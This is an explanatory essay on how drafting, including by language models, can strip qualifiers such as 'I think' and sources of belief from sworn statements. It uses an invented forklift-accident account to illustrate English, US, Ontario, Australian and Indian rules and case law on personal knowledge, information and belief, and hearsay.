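# Preserving epistemic qualifiers and sources of belief when AI drafts sworn statements

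## Sworn statements and the words that show how a person knows something

A sworn statement is a written account of facts whose maker vouches for it on pain of punishment. Courts use such statements to decide applications without hearing anyone in person. In England, the written statement also normally replaces the first stage of a witness's evidence at trial, in which their own side's lawyer would question them. A judge reading a statement wants to know the facts, how the person learned them and how sure they are. In conversation, people show how they know something and how sure they are with short phrases such as "I think", "about" and "Dana told me". These phrases are easy to lose when a lawyer or a computer program turns the conversation into finished prose.

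### Affidavits, declarations and witness statements

An affidavit is a statement made on oath. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 32*, which governs written evidence in the civil courts of England and Wales, its maker writes in the first person, opens by stating the contents "on oath", and swears the document before someone independent of the parties and their lawyers, who also signs it. These courts require affidavits for only a few purposes, such as an application for a freezing injunction (an order that stops someone from moving their assets). According to *Tips for Drafting Affidavits* (Boyd, 2025), American lawyers constantly use them to support complaints, motions to dismiss and motions for summary judgment, which ask a court to decide a case without a trial. The signer usually needs a notary present.

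In 1976, Congress added a version without the oath to US federal law. Under *28 U.S. Code § 1746*, a signed and dated declaration under penalty of perjury carries the same force as an affidavit for most purposes (depositions and oaths of office are among the exceptions). The signer doesn't need a notary and needs only to declare "under penalty of perjury that the foregoing is true and correct", as set out in FindLaw's *28 U.S.C. § 1746*. Someone signing abroad adds a reference to the laws of the United States. *Perjury Cases*, an archived page of the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, explains that prosecutors can charge a false unsworn declaration as perjury.

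English civil cases usually use witness statements, which involve no oath or official. Each ends with a statement of truth. The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 22* prescribes its wording, in which the witness confirms that they believe the facts stated are true and understand that a false statement made "without an honest belief in its truth" can lead to proceedings for contempt of court.

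The person who signs is called a deponent in the English rules on affidavits, an affiant among American lawyers, and a witness in a witness statement. Here, "declarant" covers them all, and "sworn statement" covers all three documents, although only the affidavit is sworn in the strict sense.

### Who writes the statement, and what the signature covers

English affidavits and witness statements must be in the declarant's own words "if practicable", but somebody else usually writes them. Boyd assumes that lawyers draft affidavits for clients, experts and third-party witnesses. The English judge Leggatt J said the same of witness statements in *Gestmin SGPS Sa v Credit Suisse (UK) Ltd and Another* (2013), adding that the lawyer is "inevitably conscious" of what the evidence means for the issues in the case. The Ministry of Justice's Practice Direction 57AC sets stricter rules for trials in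 the Business and Property Courts, which handle commercial disputes. A lawyer may take primary responsibility for the drafting, but the content must not go beyond the record of what the witness told the lawyer. AI is now involved as well. Mondaq's *Litigation In The Age Of AI* (2026) describes a dispute between two brothers in which two witnesses had run their trial statements through ChatGPT.

The declarant is responsible for the words of a sworn statement, even if someone else chose them. Under US federal law, a person commits perjury by willfully subscribing as true "any material matter which he does not believe to be true" (GovInfo, 2024). The maximum sentence is five years in prison (FindLaw, *18 U.S.C. § 1621*). American declarants assert that the contents are true, while English declarants assert that they believe the contents are true, but in both systems the punishment depends on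 what the signer believed. The English wording also covers anyone who "causes to be made" a false statement, which could include a drafter.

A person who signs a sworn statement vouches for its qualifying words along with everything else. Someone who signs "to the best of my recollection it was about ten past four" is vouching for a memory, but if the qualifiers are removed, they are vouching for the actual time. If a door log later puts the event at 4.25, the qualified sentence is still honest, while the unqualified one is wrong and the other side's lawyer can use the error against the witness. Boyd has seen many affiants "torn apart" in questioning after they backtracked from their own affidavits, and her remedy is to go through the draft until the affiant is comfortable with every word.

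Under Practice Direction 57AC, witnesses in the Business and Property Courts must also sign a confirmation that, on points they understand to be important, they have stated honestly how well they recall matters and whether documents have refreshed their memory. If a draft drops the witness's qualifiers about memory, that confirmation can be untrue even if every fact in the draft is correct.

### A warehouse supervisor's account

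The following account is invented. A supervisor is describing a forklift accident to an interviewer.

- **S1** "I saw the forklift come round the end of the aisle."
- **S2** "It was going fast, maybe ten miles an hour, I'm not good with speeds."
- **S3** "To the best of my recollection it was about ten past four."
- **S4** "Dana told me afterwards that the brakes had been reported the week before."
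- **S5** "I think the driver was on his phone, because he was looking down."
- **S6** "I don't remember whether the alarm sounded."

People ordinarily talk roughly this way when they are trying to be accurate, and almost every line contains a phrase that an editor tidying the text would cut.

### Kinds of qualifier

An epistemic qualifier is a word or phrase that shows how sure the declarant is or how well they remember. "I think" in S5 and "maybe" in S2 express a degree of confidence. "I'm not good with speeds" is more informative than either because it gives a reason to distrust the estimate. Sometimes the qualifier comes from the law. In Boyd's sample affidavit, a medical expert gives an opinion "to a reasonable degree of medical certainty", and Boyd tells drafters to find and follow the wording used in the relevant cases or statutes. A party could lose its evidence if the drafter replaces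 that phrase with a livelier synonym.

"To the best of my recollection" is about how well a witness remembers something. *Judging Truth from Memory* (Popplewell, 2023), a talk by an English appeal judge, describes a Greek interpreter in shipping cases whose translations of witnesses' evidence were full of "if I remember well", a literal translation of a Greek phrase. Only the witness can say whether such a phrase is a habit or expresses doubt, but a drafter may want to delete it as a habit because it appears so often. The difference matters to the courts because Practice Direction 57AC tells everyone involved to treat human memory as "fluid and malleable" and open to influences the witness may not notice. It therefore asks witnesses to describe, in their own words, how well they recall important disputed matters.

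Words of approximation show how exact a figure is, not how sure the witness is of it. In Boyd's sample affidavit about a car crash, the witness puts a car "about 100 feet" from an intersection and may be completely certain of that approximate distance. S3 contains both kinds of qualifier, but a draft that reads "at approximately 4.10 pm" keeps only the approximation. The house style also has some effect, because Practice Direction 32 calls for all numbers in figures, and "4.10" looks more exact than "ten past four" did in speech.

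Absence of memory, as in S6, is the qualifier most easily misread. "I don't remember whether the alarm sounded" leaves open whether it did, so changing it to "The alarm did not sound" adds a claim the supervisor didn't make. Changing it to "I don't remember an alarm" also suggests something the supervisor didn't say, because many listeners would take it as a hint that there was no alarm, assuming the supervisor would have noticed one.

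### Sources of belief

The source of a belief is how the declarant came to hold it, and the simplest source is perception. Under Practice Direction 57AC, a witness has personally witnessed a matter only if they experienced it through sight, hearing, smell, touch or taste, or if it was internal to their own mind, such as what they thought at the time or why they took a decision. S1 comes from perception, and the supervisor has personal knowledge of it.

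In S4 the source is another person. The supervisor heard Dana speak and can testify to that directly. But the supervisor has only Dana's word that somebody had reported the brakes, and a party who offers Dana's remark to prove the report is offering hearsay. Practice Direction 57AC makes the same distinction, between cases where it matters that someone made a remark and cases where it matters whether the remark was true. Lawyers call claims that a declarant has been told or has read, and believes, matters of "information and belief", and English rules require the declarant to mark them as such and give their source.

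Documents are a third source, which the supervisor's account does not use. In one of Boyd's samples, a bank underwriter declares that she "reviewed and relied on" a loan file and attaches it so that a reader can check. Documents can also change what a person remembers. A supervisor who looked at the maintenance log before the interview might later "remember" a date that came from the log, which is why the English confirmation covers refreshed memory.

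Inference is the hardest source to spot, because speakers often state a conclusion without the observation behind it. In S5, the supervisor gives both the conclusion (on his phone) and the observation (looking down). In Boyd's crash affidavit, the driver "appeared to lose control" of the car. A careful reader can tell from "appeared" that the loss of control is a conclusion drawn from what the witness could see, which was the car jumping the kerb.

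### Confidence and source vary separately

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, a study of how language models rewrite text, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that such phrases encode both the evidence behind a claim and the speaker's commitment to it. The two vary separately in the supervisor's six lines, so the phrases don't fit on a single scale from firm to shaky, with things seen at one end and things heard from others at the other.

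| Line | Qualifier | Source of belief |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | None | Perception |
| S2 | "maybe"; "I'm not good with speeds" | Perception |
| S3 | "to the best of my recollection"; "about" | Not given |
| S4 | None | Dana, after the event |
| S5 | "I think" | Inference from seeing the driver look down |
| S6 | "I don't remember whether" | None, since the line makes no claim about the alarm |

S2 is first-hand but full of doubt. The supervisor evidently trusts Dana, since S4 expresses no doubt even though it is second-hand. A drafter who equated hearsay with uncertainty might turn S4 into "I believe the brakes had been reported the week before", which would add a doubt the supervisor didn't express and still omit Dana as the source. "I believe" is a poor choice anyway, because it can introduce a doubt, a second-hand fact or, as in Boyd's example "I believe Karen Wheeler is a fit mother", an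 opinion the speaker may hold with full conviction.

The table has a gap at S3 because the interviewer did not find out how the supervisor knew the time. The supervisor may have looked at a clock or worked the time out from the end of a break. Rewording the statement cannot supply the answer, so the interviewer would have to go back and ask.

### A smooth draft, and what it loses

This draft of the supervisor's evidence is also invented. No model produced it.

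> At 4.10 pm the forklift came round the end of the aisle, travelling fast, at 10 miles an hour. The driver was on his phone. The brakes had been reported the week before. The alarm did not sound.

The draft reads well. It cuts the supervisor's 70 words to 38, and most of the missing words showed how the supervisor knew.

**S1** is missing "I saw". The fact is still there, and the omission does little harm on its own, but it affects how the other lines read. When no line gives its source, a reader can't tell what the supervisor saw from what Dana mentioned. Boyd suggests opening an eyewitness affidavit with a sentence such as "I witnessed" the accident. If this draft opened that way, a reader would reasonably assume that the supervisor saw everything in it.

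**S2** presents an estimate as a measurement. It omits "maybe" and the supervisor's warning about being bad at judging speeds. The other side will no doubt bring out that warning in cross-examination.

**S3** has lost both its qualifiers. The time now looks as though it came from a record.

**S4** omits Dana, the person the court would want to hear from. It also omits "afterwards", which may be worse for the supervisor. In the spoken account, the supervisor learned about the brakes after the accident. The draft leaves open the possibility that the supervisor knew for a week and let the forklift run.

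**S5** is now an unqualified accusation against the driver. It also omits the observation that he was looking down, so a reader can no longer consider that he might have been checking his load.

**S6** has changed the most, because the draft contains a claim about the alarm and the supervisor made none. The other lines only became firmer or no longer show where the information came from.

The supervisor's signature would probably catch only some of these errors. The test in both countries is honest belief, and the supervisor may honestly believe that the driver was on his phone and that Dana was right about the brakes. Someone reading quickly could sign both sentences in good faith. The alarm is different because the supervisor has no belief about it, and so could not honestly sign that sentence. Much of the accuracy therefore depends on the drafting.

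### What a language model does with an account like this

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Given an instruction and a source text, such as interview notes, it generates a new text piece by piece rather than editing the notes. A "maybe" in the notes therefore reaches the draft only if the model reproduces it or generates an equivalent.

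A request to "tidy this up" doesn't specify whether a word like "maybe" should be cut as clutter or kept as evidence. Belem and colleagues gave models deliberately simple, everyday instructions like this and found that the rewritten sentence often differed in certainty from the original. The Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents* gives a hypothetical closer to witness evidence, in which an employee asks an assistant to polish notes about a failed software project and the result has stronger causal language than the notes, or inferences the employee never drew.

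## Rules that require a statement to give its sources of information and belief

Lawyers were tidying witnesses' accounts long before language models existed, and courts already have rules that limit what a statement can leave out. Most of these rules concern the source of a belief, and a declarant usually needs either personal knowledge of a fact or a named source for it. Rules about confidence are much rarer. Of the rules described here, only the English ones for commercial trials expressly instruct witnesses to state how well they remember something.

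### The general rule in England and Wales

The Ministry of Justice's Practice Direction 32 requires affidavits (paragraph 4.2) and witness statements (paragraph 18.2) to indicate which of their contents come from the declarant's own knowledge and which are matters of information or belief. They must also give the source of every matter of information or belief.

The word "indicate" does not require any particular wording, so ordinary speech can satisfy the rule. "Dana told me afterwards that the brakes had been reported the week before" shows that the supervisor is passing on information and names its source. A solicitor would probably add only Dana's surname and job.

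Many English statements open with a standard declaration that the facts are within the witness's own knowledge unless the statement shows otherwise. This works only if the drafter marks every exception. If the brakes sentence appears further down without Dana's name, the statement will present the report as something the supervisor knew about first-hand, which is worse than having no declaration.

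On a natural reading of the rule, a conclusion is also a matter of belief. In S5, the supervisor saw the driver looking down and concluded that he was on his phone. To comply, a draft has to keep the words "because he was looking down", which give the source of that belief.

A witness statement must also describe how it was prepared, for example in a face-to-face interview, by telephone or through an interpreter. If the supervisor notices that "about" was dropped from the time and writes it back in by hand, the supervisor must initial the change. On an affidavit, the person administering the oath must initial it too. Without the required initials, the party needs the court's permission to use the document.

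A judge may refuse to admit a statement that breaks these rules on form, and may also refuse to let the party recover the cost of preparing it. The judge can also permit the use of a defective statement, so a missing source does not automatically exclude the evidence.

### Stricter rules for commercial trials

Gatehouse Chambers' *A new approach to witness statements in the Business and Property Courts* (2021) traces Practice Direction 57AC to a working group's complaint about "over-long, over-lawyered" trial statements. The Practice Direction applies to trial statements signed on or after 6 April 2021, but not to affidavits or interim statements. Witnesses must still separate knowledge from information and belief, as Practice Direction 32 requires.

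Under the Ministry of Justice's Practice Direction 57AC, a trial statement may set out only facts within the witness's personal knowledge. The Statement of Best Practice attached to the direction still lets a party rely on Dana's remark as hearsay, because the supervisor heard Dana make it. However, the supervisor can't present the report about the brakes as a fact observed first-hand. English civil courts have admitted hearsay generally since the Civil Evidence Act 1995, and the judge decides how much weight it deserves.

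The duty to describe one's recall in one's own words applies only to important disputed facts, and only where practicable. If documents have refreshed the witness's memory of those facts, the statement should identify the documents and explain how and when they did so. So if the time of the accident is in dispute, "to the best of my recollection" in S3 is something the rules call for. A stock sentence about memory that the firm pastes into every statement would not be in the supervisor's own words.

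The Statement of Best Practice also regulates the route from interview to draft:

1. The lawyer explains what a trial statement is for, before taking any evidence if practicable, and makes sure the witness has read or heard the confirmation they will sign.
2. The interviewer uses open questions as far as possible and avoids leading questions on important contentious matters.
3. The lawyers make a full, accurate and dated record of the interview and keep it.
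4. Whoever drafts the statement takes its content from that record and doesn't go beyond it.
5. If something is missing, the lawyer puts a non-leading question to the witness instead of proposing content for the witness to approve, amend or reject.

The fifth step matters for S3, where the interviewer never learned how the supervisor knew the time. The lawyer may ask how, but should not write "I looked at the clock on the wall" and wait to see whether the supervisor objects. This rule is in paragraph 3.13, which the Civil Justice Council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, also refers to in its proposals.

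A statement should also go through as few drafts as practicable, because repeatedly going back over it "may corrupt rather than improve recollection". A witness who has read "The driver was on his phone" in four drafts may come to remember seeing the phone, even if they never did.

The lawyer responsible for explaining all this to the witness signs a certificate that they believe the statement complies. If it doesn't, the court can strike out some or all of it, order a new draft, make the party pay costs or require the witness to give the evidence orally. The law firm Browne Jacobson reports that in *McKinney Plant & Safety Ltd v Construction Industry Training Board* (2022), the court let the claimant replace a statement that broke the rules but ordered it to pay the defendant's costs.

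### Personal knowledge in US federal courts

American federal courts have a stricter rule for summary judgment. Under Rule 56(c)(4) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an affidavit or declaration must be made on personal knowledge, set out facts that would be admissible in evidence, and show that the declarant is competent to testify about them. Because of that last condition, the declaration itself has to show that the supervisor was in the aisle.

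Rule 602 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets the equivalent requirement for testimony. A witness may testify to a matter only if there is enough evidence to support a finding that they have personal knowledge of it, and their own testimony can supply that evidence. This is a low bar, because the judge only has to decide that someone could reasonably make the finding.

According to the advisory committee's note printed with the U.S. Code's *Rule 602. Need for Personal Knowledge*, witnesses must have had an opportunity to observe the fact and must actually have observed it. The committee also accepted that personal knowledge can consist of what a witness thinks they know from their own perception. A witness can therefore have personal knowledge and still be unsure. The supervisor saw the forklift moving, so "maybe ten miles an hour, I'm not good with speeds" is a hesitant account of something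 the supervisor perceived. The note also distinguishes hearing a statement from knowing its subject, so Rule 602 lets the supervisor testify that Dana spoke, but not that anyone reported the brakes.

The U.S. Code's *Unsworn declarations under penalty of perjury* requires a declarant to state, in substance, that the declaration is "true and correct", but this wording doesn't make up for a lack of personal knowledge. A court could still disregard the supervisor's declaration about the maintenance report even if it used the required wording exactly.

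A declaration is not usually admissible at a trial, where the witness would have to appear. According to LexisNexis' *Submitting Evidence in Support of a Motion for Summary Judgment*, a practice note for lawyers, courts can still consider a declaration's contents on such a motion if the declarant could testify to the same facts in person. They do not consider hearsay that the declarant could not repeat at trial, or facts that the declarant merely believes or states on information and belief.

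### Ontario, Australia and India

Ontario's rule 39.01(4) allows an affidavit for a motion to include statements of information and belief if it specifies the source of the information and the fact of the belief. The supervisor would therefore have to name Dana and state that they believe her. Writing only "Dana told me" would identify the source without committing the supervisor to believing her. For an application, which can decide a case outright, rule 39.01(5) allows statements of information and belief only about facts that are not contentious.

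Under section 75 of Australia's Evidence Act 1995, the hearsay rule does not apply in an interlocutory proceeding (one that doesn't finally decide the case) if the party offering the evidence also offers evidence of its source. The party could provide the evidence of the source through another document or another witness.

In India, Order XIX rule 3 of the Code of Civil Procedure confines affidavits to facts that the deponent can prove from their own knowledge. On interlocutory applications, the court may also admit statements of belief if the deponent gives the grounds. "Grounds" fits an inference better than "source", since the ground for S5 is an observation, not a person or document. A party that puts unnecessary hearsay in an affidavit normally has to pay the affidavit's costs.

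### Why interim hearings admit what a trial may not

An interim order is usually temporary. A judge deciding whether to freeze a bank account or preserve a damaged forklift doesn't make final findings about who is telling the truth, and may have only hours to act. If each fact had to come from the person who perceived it, the applicant might need statements from a dozen people before the hearing. Lawyers make some interim statements, as the Civil Justice Council notes, and much of what a lawyer knows about a client's dispute is second-hand.

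The requirement to give a source protects the other side when nobody will be cross-examined. The opponent can telephone Dana, or point out that she was on leave that week, only if the statement names her as the source of the claim about the brakes. The judge also needs the source to decide how much weight to give the claim, because a remark from the head of maintenance deserves more than canteen gossip.

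At a trial the findings are final, and there is time to call the people who saw what happened. Summary judgment can also end a case for good, but without anyone hearing a witness. US federal courts address this problem by considering what evidence could be given at trial. The judge grants summary judgment only if there is no genuine dispute about a fact that matters to the case, and evidence that nobody could give at trial can't show that a trial is needed.

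Some other countries allow statements on information and belief at summary judgment. An English summary-judgment application is not a "final trial hearing" under Practice Direction 57AC, so Practice Direction 32 applies and the witness may state information and belief with the source. Ontario's rule 20.02 also allows such statements, but the judge may draw an adverse inference against a party that failed to provide evidence from someone with personal knowledge of a contested fact. The supervisor's sentence about Dana could therefore be considered in London or Toronto but excluded in a federal court in New York.

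### The supervisor's six lines under two sets of rules

Suppose an injured worker sues the company that runs the warehouse. In the American version, a party uses the supervisor's declaration on a motion for summary judgment. In the English version, a party uses the supervisor's statement to ask for an order preserving the forklift. The suggested wording is invented, and only the supervisor can confirm any details it adds.

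| Line | US summary-judgment declaration | English interim witness statement |
|---|---|---|
| S1, the forklift | Yes. "I saw the forklift come round the end of the aisle." | Yes, as own knowledge, in the same words. |
| S2, the speed | Yes, as an estimate from what the supervisor saw. Keep "maybe" and the warning about judging speeds. | Yes, as own knowledge. Keep both qualifiers. |
| S3, the time | Yes, if the supervisor perceived the time, for example by seeing a clock. State how, and keep "to the best of my recollection". | Yes. If the time came from a clock, it is own knowledge. If it came from a person or a log, name the source. |
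| S4, the brakes | Not as proof that anyone reported the brakes, unless the hearsay rules make an exception. Otherwise the party needs someone who made or received the report. | Yes, as information. "Dana [surname] told me after the accident that the brakes had been reported the week before." |
| S5, the phone | "I saw the driver looking down" may go in. "I think he was on his phone" will probably count for nothing. | Yes, as a belief with its basis. "I think the driver was on his phone, because he was looking down." |
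| S6, the alarm | Yes, but it supports no finding either way. "I do not remember whether the alarm sounded." | Yes, with the same wording and the same limit. |

The English statement can include all six lines almost as the supervisor spoke them. The American declaration probably omits S4 and half of S5, the two lines most damaging to the company and the driver.

Whether S4 can be used depends on who offers it and why. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, an employee's remark about a matter within their job, made while they still work for the company, is not hearsay when the opposing party offers it against the company. If Dana works in maintenance at the warehouse, the injured worker may be able to use her remark. The worker needs Dana's name to make that argument, and a draft that reads "The brakes had been reported the week before" has removed it.

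### Decisions on missing sources

In *Re J.L. Young Manufacturing Co* (1900), the English Court of Appeal treated affidavits on information and belief as worthless if they did not identify the source. Modern English judges have more discretion and sometimes let the party correct the evidence. Civil Litigation Brief's *Giving the source of information and belief in witness statements* (2021) describes two judgments by Chief Master Marsh, a High Court judge who dealt with procedural applications. In the first, he criticised a defendant's evidence for failing to give its sources. The defendant had supplied them by the time of the second, and its application succeeded.

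Mondaq's *Witness Statements* reports a decision in which Marsh found a claimant's statement defective because it gave no source for some of its assertions. The defect is procedural and doesn't imply that anyone lied or that the information was wrong. The solicitor may have had a reliable informant and left out the name.

New York's state courts also require evidence from a person with knowledge of the facts before they grant summary judgment, and an appeal court applied that rule to a mortgage lender in 2024. New York Appellate Digest's *In This Foreclosure Action, Plaintiff’s Counsel’s Affidavit* (2024) explains that the lender tried to prove the borrower's default with an affidavit from its lawyer. The lawyer's only source was the complaint, the document in which the lender alleged the default. The affidavit therefore added no evidence to the allegation, and the court reversed the decision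 below.

In another New York decision, published by New York Courts, the court called an affidavit by a man named Johnson "cursory" and refused summary judgment because he had not specified the basis of his "purported knowledge". A drafter who removes every sign of where a claim came from is likely to create the same defect.

Disclosing the source of a belief can also lead a court to disregard the evidence. In *Oluyomi v. Napolitano*, a federal employee who had been denied a promotion relied on affidavits from two co-workers to show that his employer's reasons were a pretext. Both acknowledged that they had no part in the hiring process. The appeal court concluded that they had no personal knowledge of the selection criteria or of how his interview went, so their affidavits did not support his case. That was the right result, and the court could reach it because the co-workers were frank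 in their affidavits about what they didn't know.

### Decisions on "I believe"

Federal appeals courts have rejected affidavits that state only belief. In the Second Circuit's *King v. Livent Inc* (2005), defendants Drabinsky and Gottlieb needed evidence of their own state of mind. They submitted an affidavit from Topol, who wrote that he believed they had relied on professional advisers. The court said the affidavit recited this "uselessly" and held that allegations based on belief alone do not count against summary judgment.

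The leading case in the federal courts of Florida, Georgia and Alabama is *Pace v. Capobianco* (2002), which arose from a fatal police shooting. Judge Edmondson accepted the plaintiff's version of disputed facts wherever "sufficient, competent evidence" supported it. A statement of belief doesn't meet that standard. Under the rule from *Pace*, as summarised in the later decision *Eric Wendell Holloman v. Jacksonville Housing Auth*, an affidavit stating only that someone "believes" a fact exists cannot defeat summary judgment, and neither can a statement based even partly on information and belief. Because partial reliance is enough to disqualify a statement, there is good reason to separate sources sentence by sentence. If the supervisor's account of the forklift and Dana's account of the brakes share a sentence that begins "On information and belief", the opponent can attack the whole sentence.

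In these cases, American courts exclude belief without perception, but they don't exclude evidence just because it is uncertain. "I saw the car and I think it was blue" rests on sight, and the committee's note to Rule 602 leaves room for it. "I believe the car was blue" could come from sight, a police report or a guess. Without the words "I saw", a judge can't tell which, and after *Pace* the party offering the statement will probably lose the argument.

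### How courts read "to the best of my knowledge"

Stock phrases such as "to my knowledge" cause trouble because people use them both to claim knowledge and to disclaim it. Judge Sack's (2009) decision in *SCR v. Warshawsky* depended on one of these phrases. Jerome and Ari Warshawsky, a father and son, had guaranteed the debts of their family business. Their agreement barred junior creditors from collecting on the guarantees until the business had repaid its senior creditor, First Capital. SCR, which had taken over the junior debts, sued the Warshawskys, whose defence required showing that First Capital was still owed money. Their main evidence was a sentence in Jerome's affidavit: "To my knowledge, First Capital has not been paid in full."

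The trial judge treated "to my knowledge" like "upon information and belief" and gave judgment for SCR. The appeal court read the phrase as "I know that", because Jerome had been a vice president of the business and had sworn that he was "fully familiar with the facts and circumstances". The decision revived the dispute over guarantees of about $2.5 million.

Sack distinguished three phrases:

| Phrase | How the court read it |
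|---|---|
| "to my knowledge" | A claim to know, in an affidavit that also showed why the declarant would know |
| "upon information and belief" | Ordinarily, that the declarant has reason to believe the fact but no personal knowledge of it |
| "to the best of my knowledge" | It "seems to inject a level of uncertainty"; the court did not decide whether such a statement is enough |

The rest of the affidavit mattered more than the phrase "to my knowledge". In a footnote, the court set aside earlier cases that had rejected the phrase, partly because the affidavits in them made no claim to personal knowledge. A drafter who has recorded how the declarant knows something can usually omit the phrase, which is unlikely to make up for a missing explanation.

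"To the best of my knowledge" often appears only once, at the end, as in "The foregoing is true to the best of my knowledge, information and belief". There it qualifies everything equally, both the forklift the supervisor saw and the report the supervisor only heard about, so the reader still can't tell which is firsthand. This wording would not satisfy Practice Direction 32, which requires a statement to give the source of each matter of information or belief. In a federal declaration it also departs from the statutory form, and the other side may argue that the signer never vouched for the contents as true.

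When a witness attaches "to the best of my recollection" to a particular fact, the phrase implies that the witness was there and has a memory of it, which may be faulty. A drafter who replaces "recollection" with "knowledge" because the phrases sound interchangeable removes the hint that the witness perceived anything.

### The temptation to delete the words

These cases give a drafter a reason to remove "I believe", since a court may disregard a sentence that contains the phrase, and deleting it may allow the client's case to continue. Sack came close to recommending the edit when he called it "perhaps unfortunate" that the drafter, "likely not Mr. Warshawsky himself", had written "to my knowledge" when a plain statement would have avoided the issue. The edit would have been harmless for Jerome Warshawsky, since the court understood him to be claiming knowledge anyway.

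Deleting "I believe" is proper only if the declarant does know. Suppose the supervisor also told the interviewer, "I believe Marcus was driving." If the supervisor saw Marcus's face and says "I believe" out of habit, "I saw Marcus driving" is accurate and stronger. If the supervisor saw the driver only from behind, an honest draft needs more detail: "I saw the driver from behind. He was about Marcus's height and build, and I believe it was Marcus." If the supervisor believes it only because Marcus's name was on the rota when they checked it afterwards, they have no first-hand knowledge of who was driving, and a party in an American court needs the rota itself or another witness.

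The interview notes may contain the same sentence in all three situations. Neither a lawyer nor a language model can tell from the notes which one applies, so somebody has to ask the supervisor. An instruction such as "make this admissible" is risky for the same reason, because a model can follow it by deleting "I believe", and the declaration will then look competent whether or not the supervisor saw Marcus.

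Deleting "I believe" may not even help the client. Without it, Topol's sentence would have been a flat assertion about what two other people were thinking, which he still could not have known. Johnson's affidavit failed because it gave no basis for his knowledge. Rule 56(c)(4) requires the declarant to show competence to testify. A drafter can do that only by adding what the declarant saw, heard or did, and if there is nothing to add, the declarant is the wrong witness for that fact.

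In English interim evidence, a party is less tempted to pass off Dana's information as the supervisor's own, because the supervisor can say "I believe" as long as the statement gives the source. Passing it off also risks having the statement rejected. Commercial trials are closer to the American position, because a lawyer who wants a fact in the statement has to fit it within the witness's personal knowledge.

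### Warrant affidavits

Police officers in the US can base an affidavit for a search warrant on hearsay, including what informants tell them. The judge deciding whether to issue the warrant hears only from the police, so relies on the affidavit to separate what the officer observed from what others reported.

*Franks v. Delaware* (1978) involved an alleged error of this kind. The affidavit stated that the officers who signed it had spoken to two people at the suspect's workplace about the clothes he usually wore. The defence wanted to show that those officers had never interviewed the two people, and that anything the two had told another officer differed somewhat from what the affidavit reported. The Supreme Court held that a defendant can get a hearing by making a substantial preliminary showing that the affidavit contains a deliberate or reckless falsehood that was needed to justify the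 warrant. If the defendant proves this at the hearing, and the rest of the affidavit doesn't establish probable cause, the court must exclude what the police found.

Negligence and innocent mistakes are not enough to invalidate a warrant under *Franks*. If drafting software changed "an informant told me" to "I observed" and the officer missed it, a court might well call that negligent and uphold the warrant. An officer who knew that the software tended to do this and signed without reading would find it much harder to rebut an accusation of recklessness.

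### Punishment and cross-examination

Someone who dishonestly signs an English witness statement can face up to two years in prison for contempt, and a false affidavit can also lead to prosecution for perjury. The US Department of Justice notes that both main federal perjury statutes expressly refer to unsworn declarations. A supervisor who sincerely believes the brakes had been reported has not committed contempt or perjury merely because the draft left out Dana.

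The standard wording around the facts creates the greater danger. American declarations commonly open with "I have personal knowledge of the facts stated below", and in an English commercial trial the witness confirms that the statement sets out only their personal knowledge and recollection. If the brakes sentence appears in such a document without naming Dana as the source, the supervisor is claiming personal knowledge of the report that they know they don't have. A prosecution over one sentence would be surprising, particularly if a lawyer chose the words and the supervisor didn't notice. But the supervisor could no longer answer the whole accusation by saying they believed the sentence was true, because they also claimed to know it personally.

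Federal judges can also act without a prosecutor when a party submits a summary-judgment declaration in bad faith. Rule 56(h) allows the judge to make that party pay the other side's resulting expenses and to hold the party or its lawyer in contempt.

Cross-examination is a far more common consequence. Opposing counsel can ask the supervisor whether they saw a phone, and an honest supervisor will say no, the driver was looking down. Counsel then reads out "The driver was on his phone" from the signed statement and asks why the supervisor swore to it. The supervisor has no good answer to this. Replying "The lawyer wrote it" suggests that they sign things without reading them, and counsel will invite the court to question the other sentences, including S1, which was accurate.

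In the US, a supervisor's declaration that the driver was holding a phone may be useless if the supervisor has already said in a deposition (questioning under oath before trial) that they saw no phone. Federal courts generally disregard a declaration that contradicts the declarant's own earlier deposition without a good explanation, because otherwise a party could invent a factual dispute to avoid summary judgment.

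The interview record would often show what the supervisor originally said, but the other side may never see it. Practice Direction 57AC requires lawyers to keep the record, but any legal privilege that protects it still applies. Opponents are more likely to get a recording made by someone else, such as the police or an insurer, and can then compare the transcript with the signed statement. If the transcript contains "I think" and the statement doesn't, counsel can ask the witness why.

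## How qualifiers are lost between the interview and the signed text

A single careless rewrite or several careful ones could turn the supervisor's spoken account into the smooth draft quoted earlier. An account usually goes through several versions before anyone signs it, and whoever prepares each version often works from the previous one, not from the recording. A qualifier lost at one stage stays out unless somebody goes back to check.

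### Six stages of one account

This table follows three of the supervisor's lines from the interview to the smooth draft. The versions in between are invented.

| Stage | Made from | S2, the speed | S3, the time | S6, the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | The supervisor's memory | "It was going fast, maybe ten miles an hour, I'm not good with speeds." | "To the best of my recollection it was about ten past four." | "I don't remember whether the alarm sounded." |
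| Transcript | The audio | "It was going fast, maybe 10 miles an hour. I'm not good with speeds." | "To the best of my recollection it was about 4.10." | "I don't remember whether the alarm sounded." |
| Summary | The transcript | "Fast, approx. 10 mph" | "Approx. 4.10 pm" | "Alarm: doesn't recall" |
| First draft | The summary | "It was travelling fast, at approximately 10 miles an hour." | "This was at approximately 4.10 pm." | "I do not recall an alarm." |
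| Edited draft | The first draft | "It was travelling fast, at about 10 miles an hour." | "This was at 4.10 pm." | "I heard no alarm." |
| Final text | The edited draft | "travelling fast, at 10 miles an hour" | "At 4.10 pm" | "The alarm did not sound." |

A badly worded interview question can stop the supervisor from voicing a doubt. If the interviewer asks "So it was doing ten miles an hour?", the supervisor might just say yes, and the recording would then contain no qualifier to preserve.

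The transcript in the table loses few qualifiers. An interviewer taking notes by hand would probably lose more, because people writing quickly try to record the facts, and a remark like "I'm not good with speeds" doesn't look like a fact.

The summary does the most harm. It reduces the transcript to points under headings and replaces "maybe" with "approx.", which turns a doubt into an approximation. It also drops the warning about speeds and the phrase "to the best of my recollection". S6 loses only the word "whether", but without it, a drafter expanding "Alarm: doesn't recall" into a sentence has to guess between "I do not recall whether the alarm sounded" and "I do not recall an alarm".

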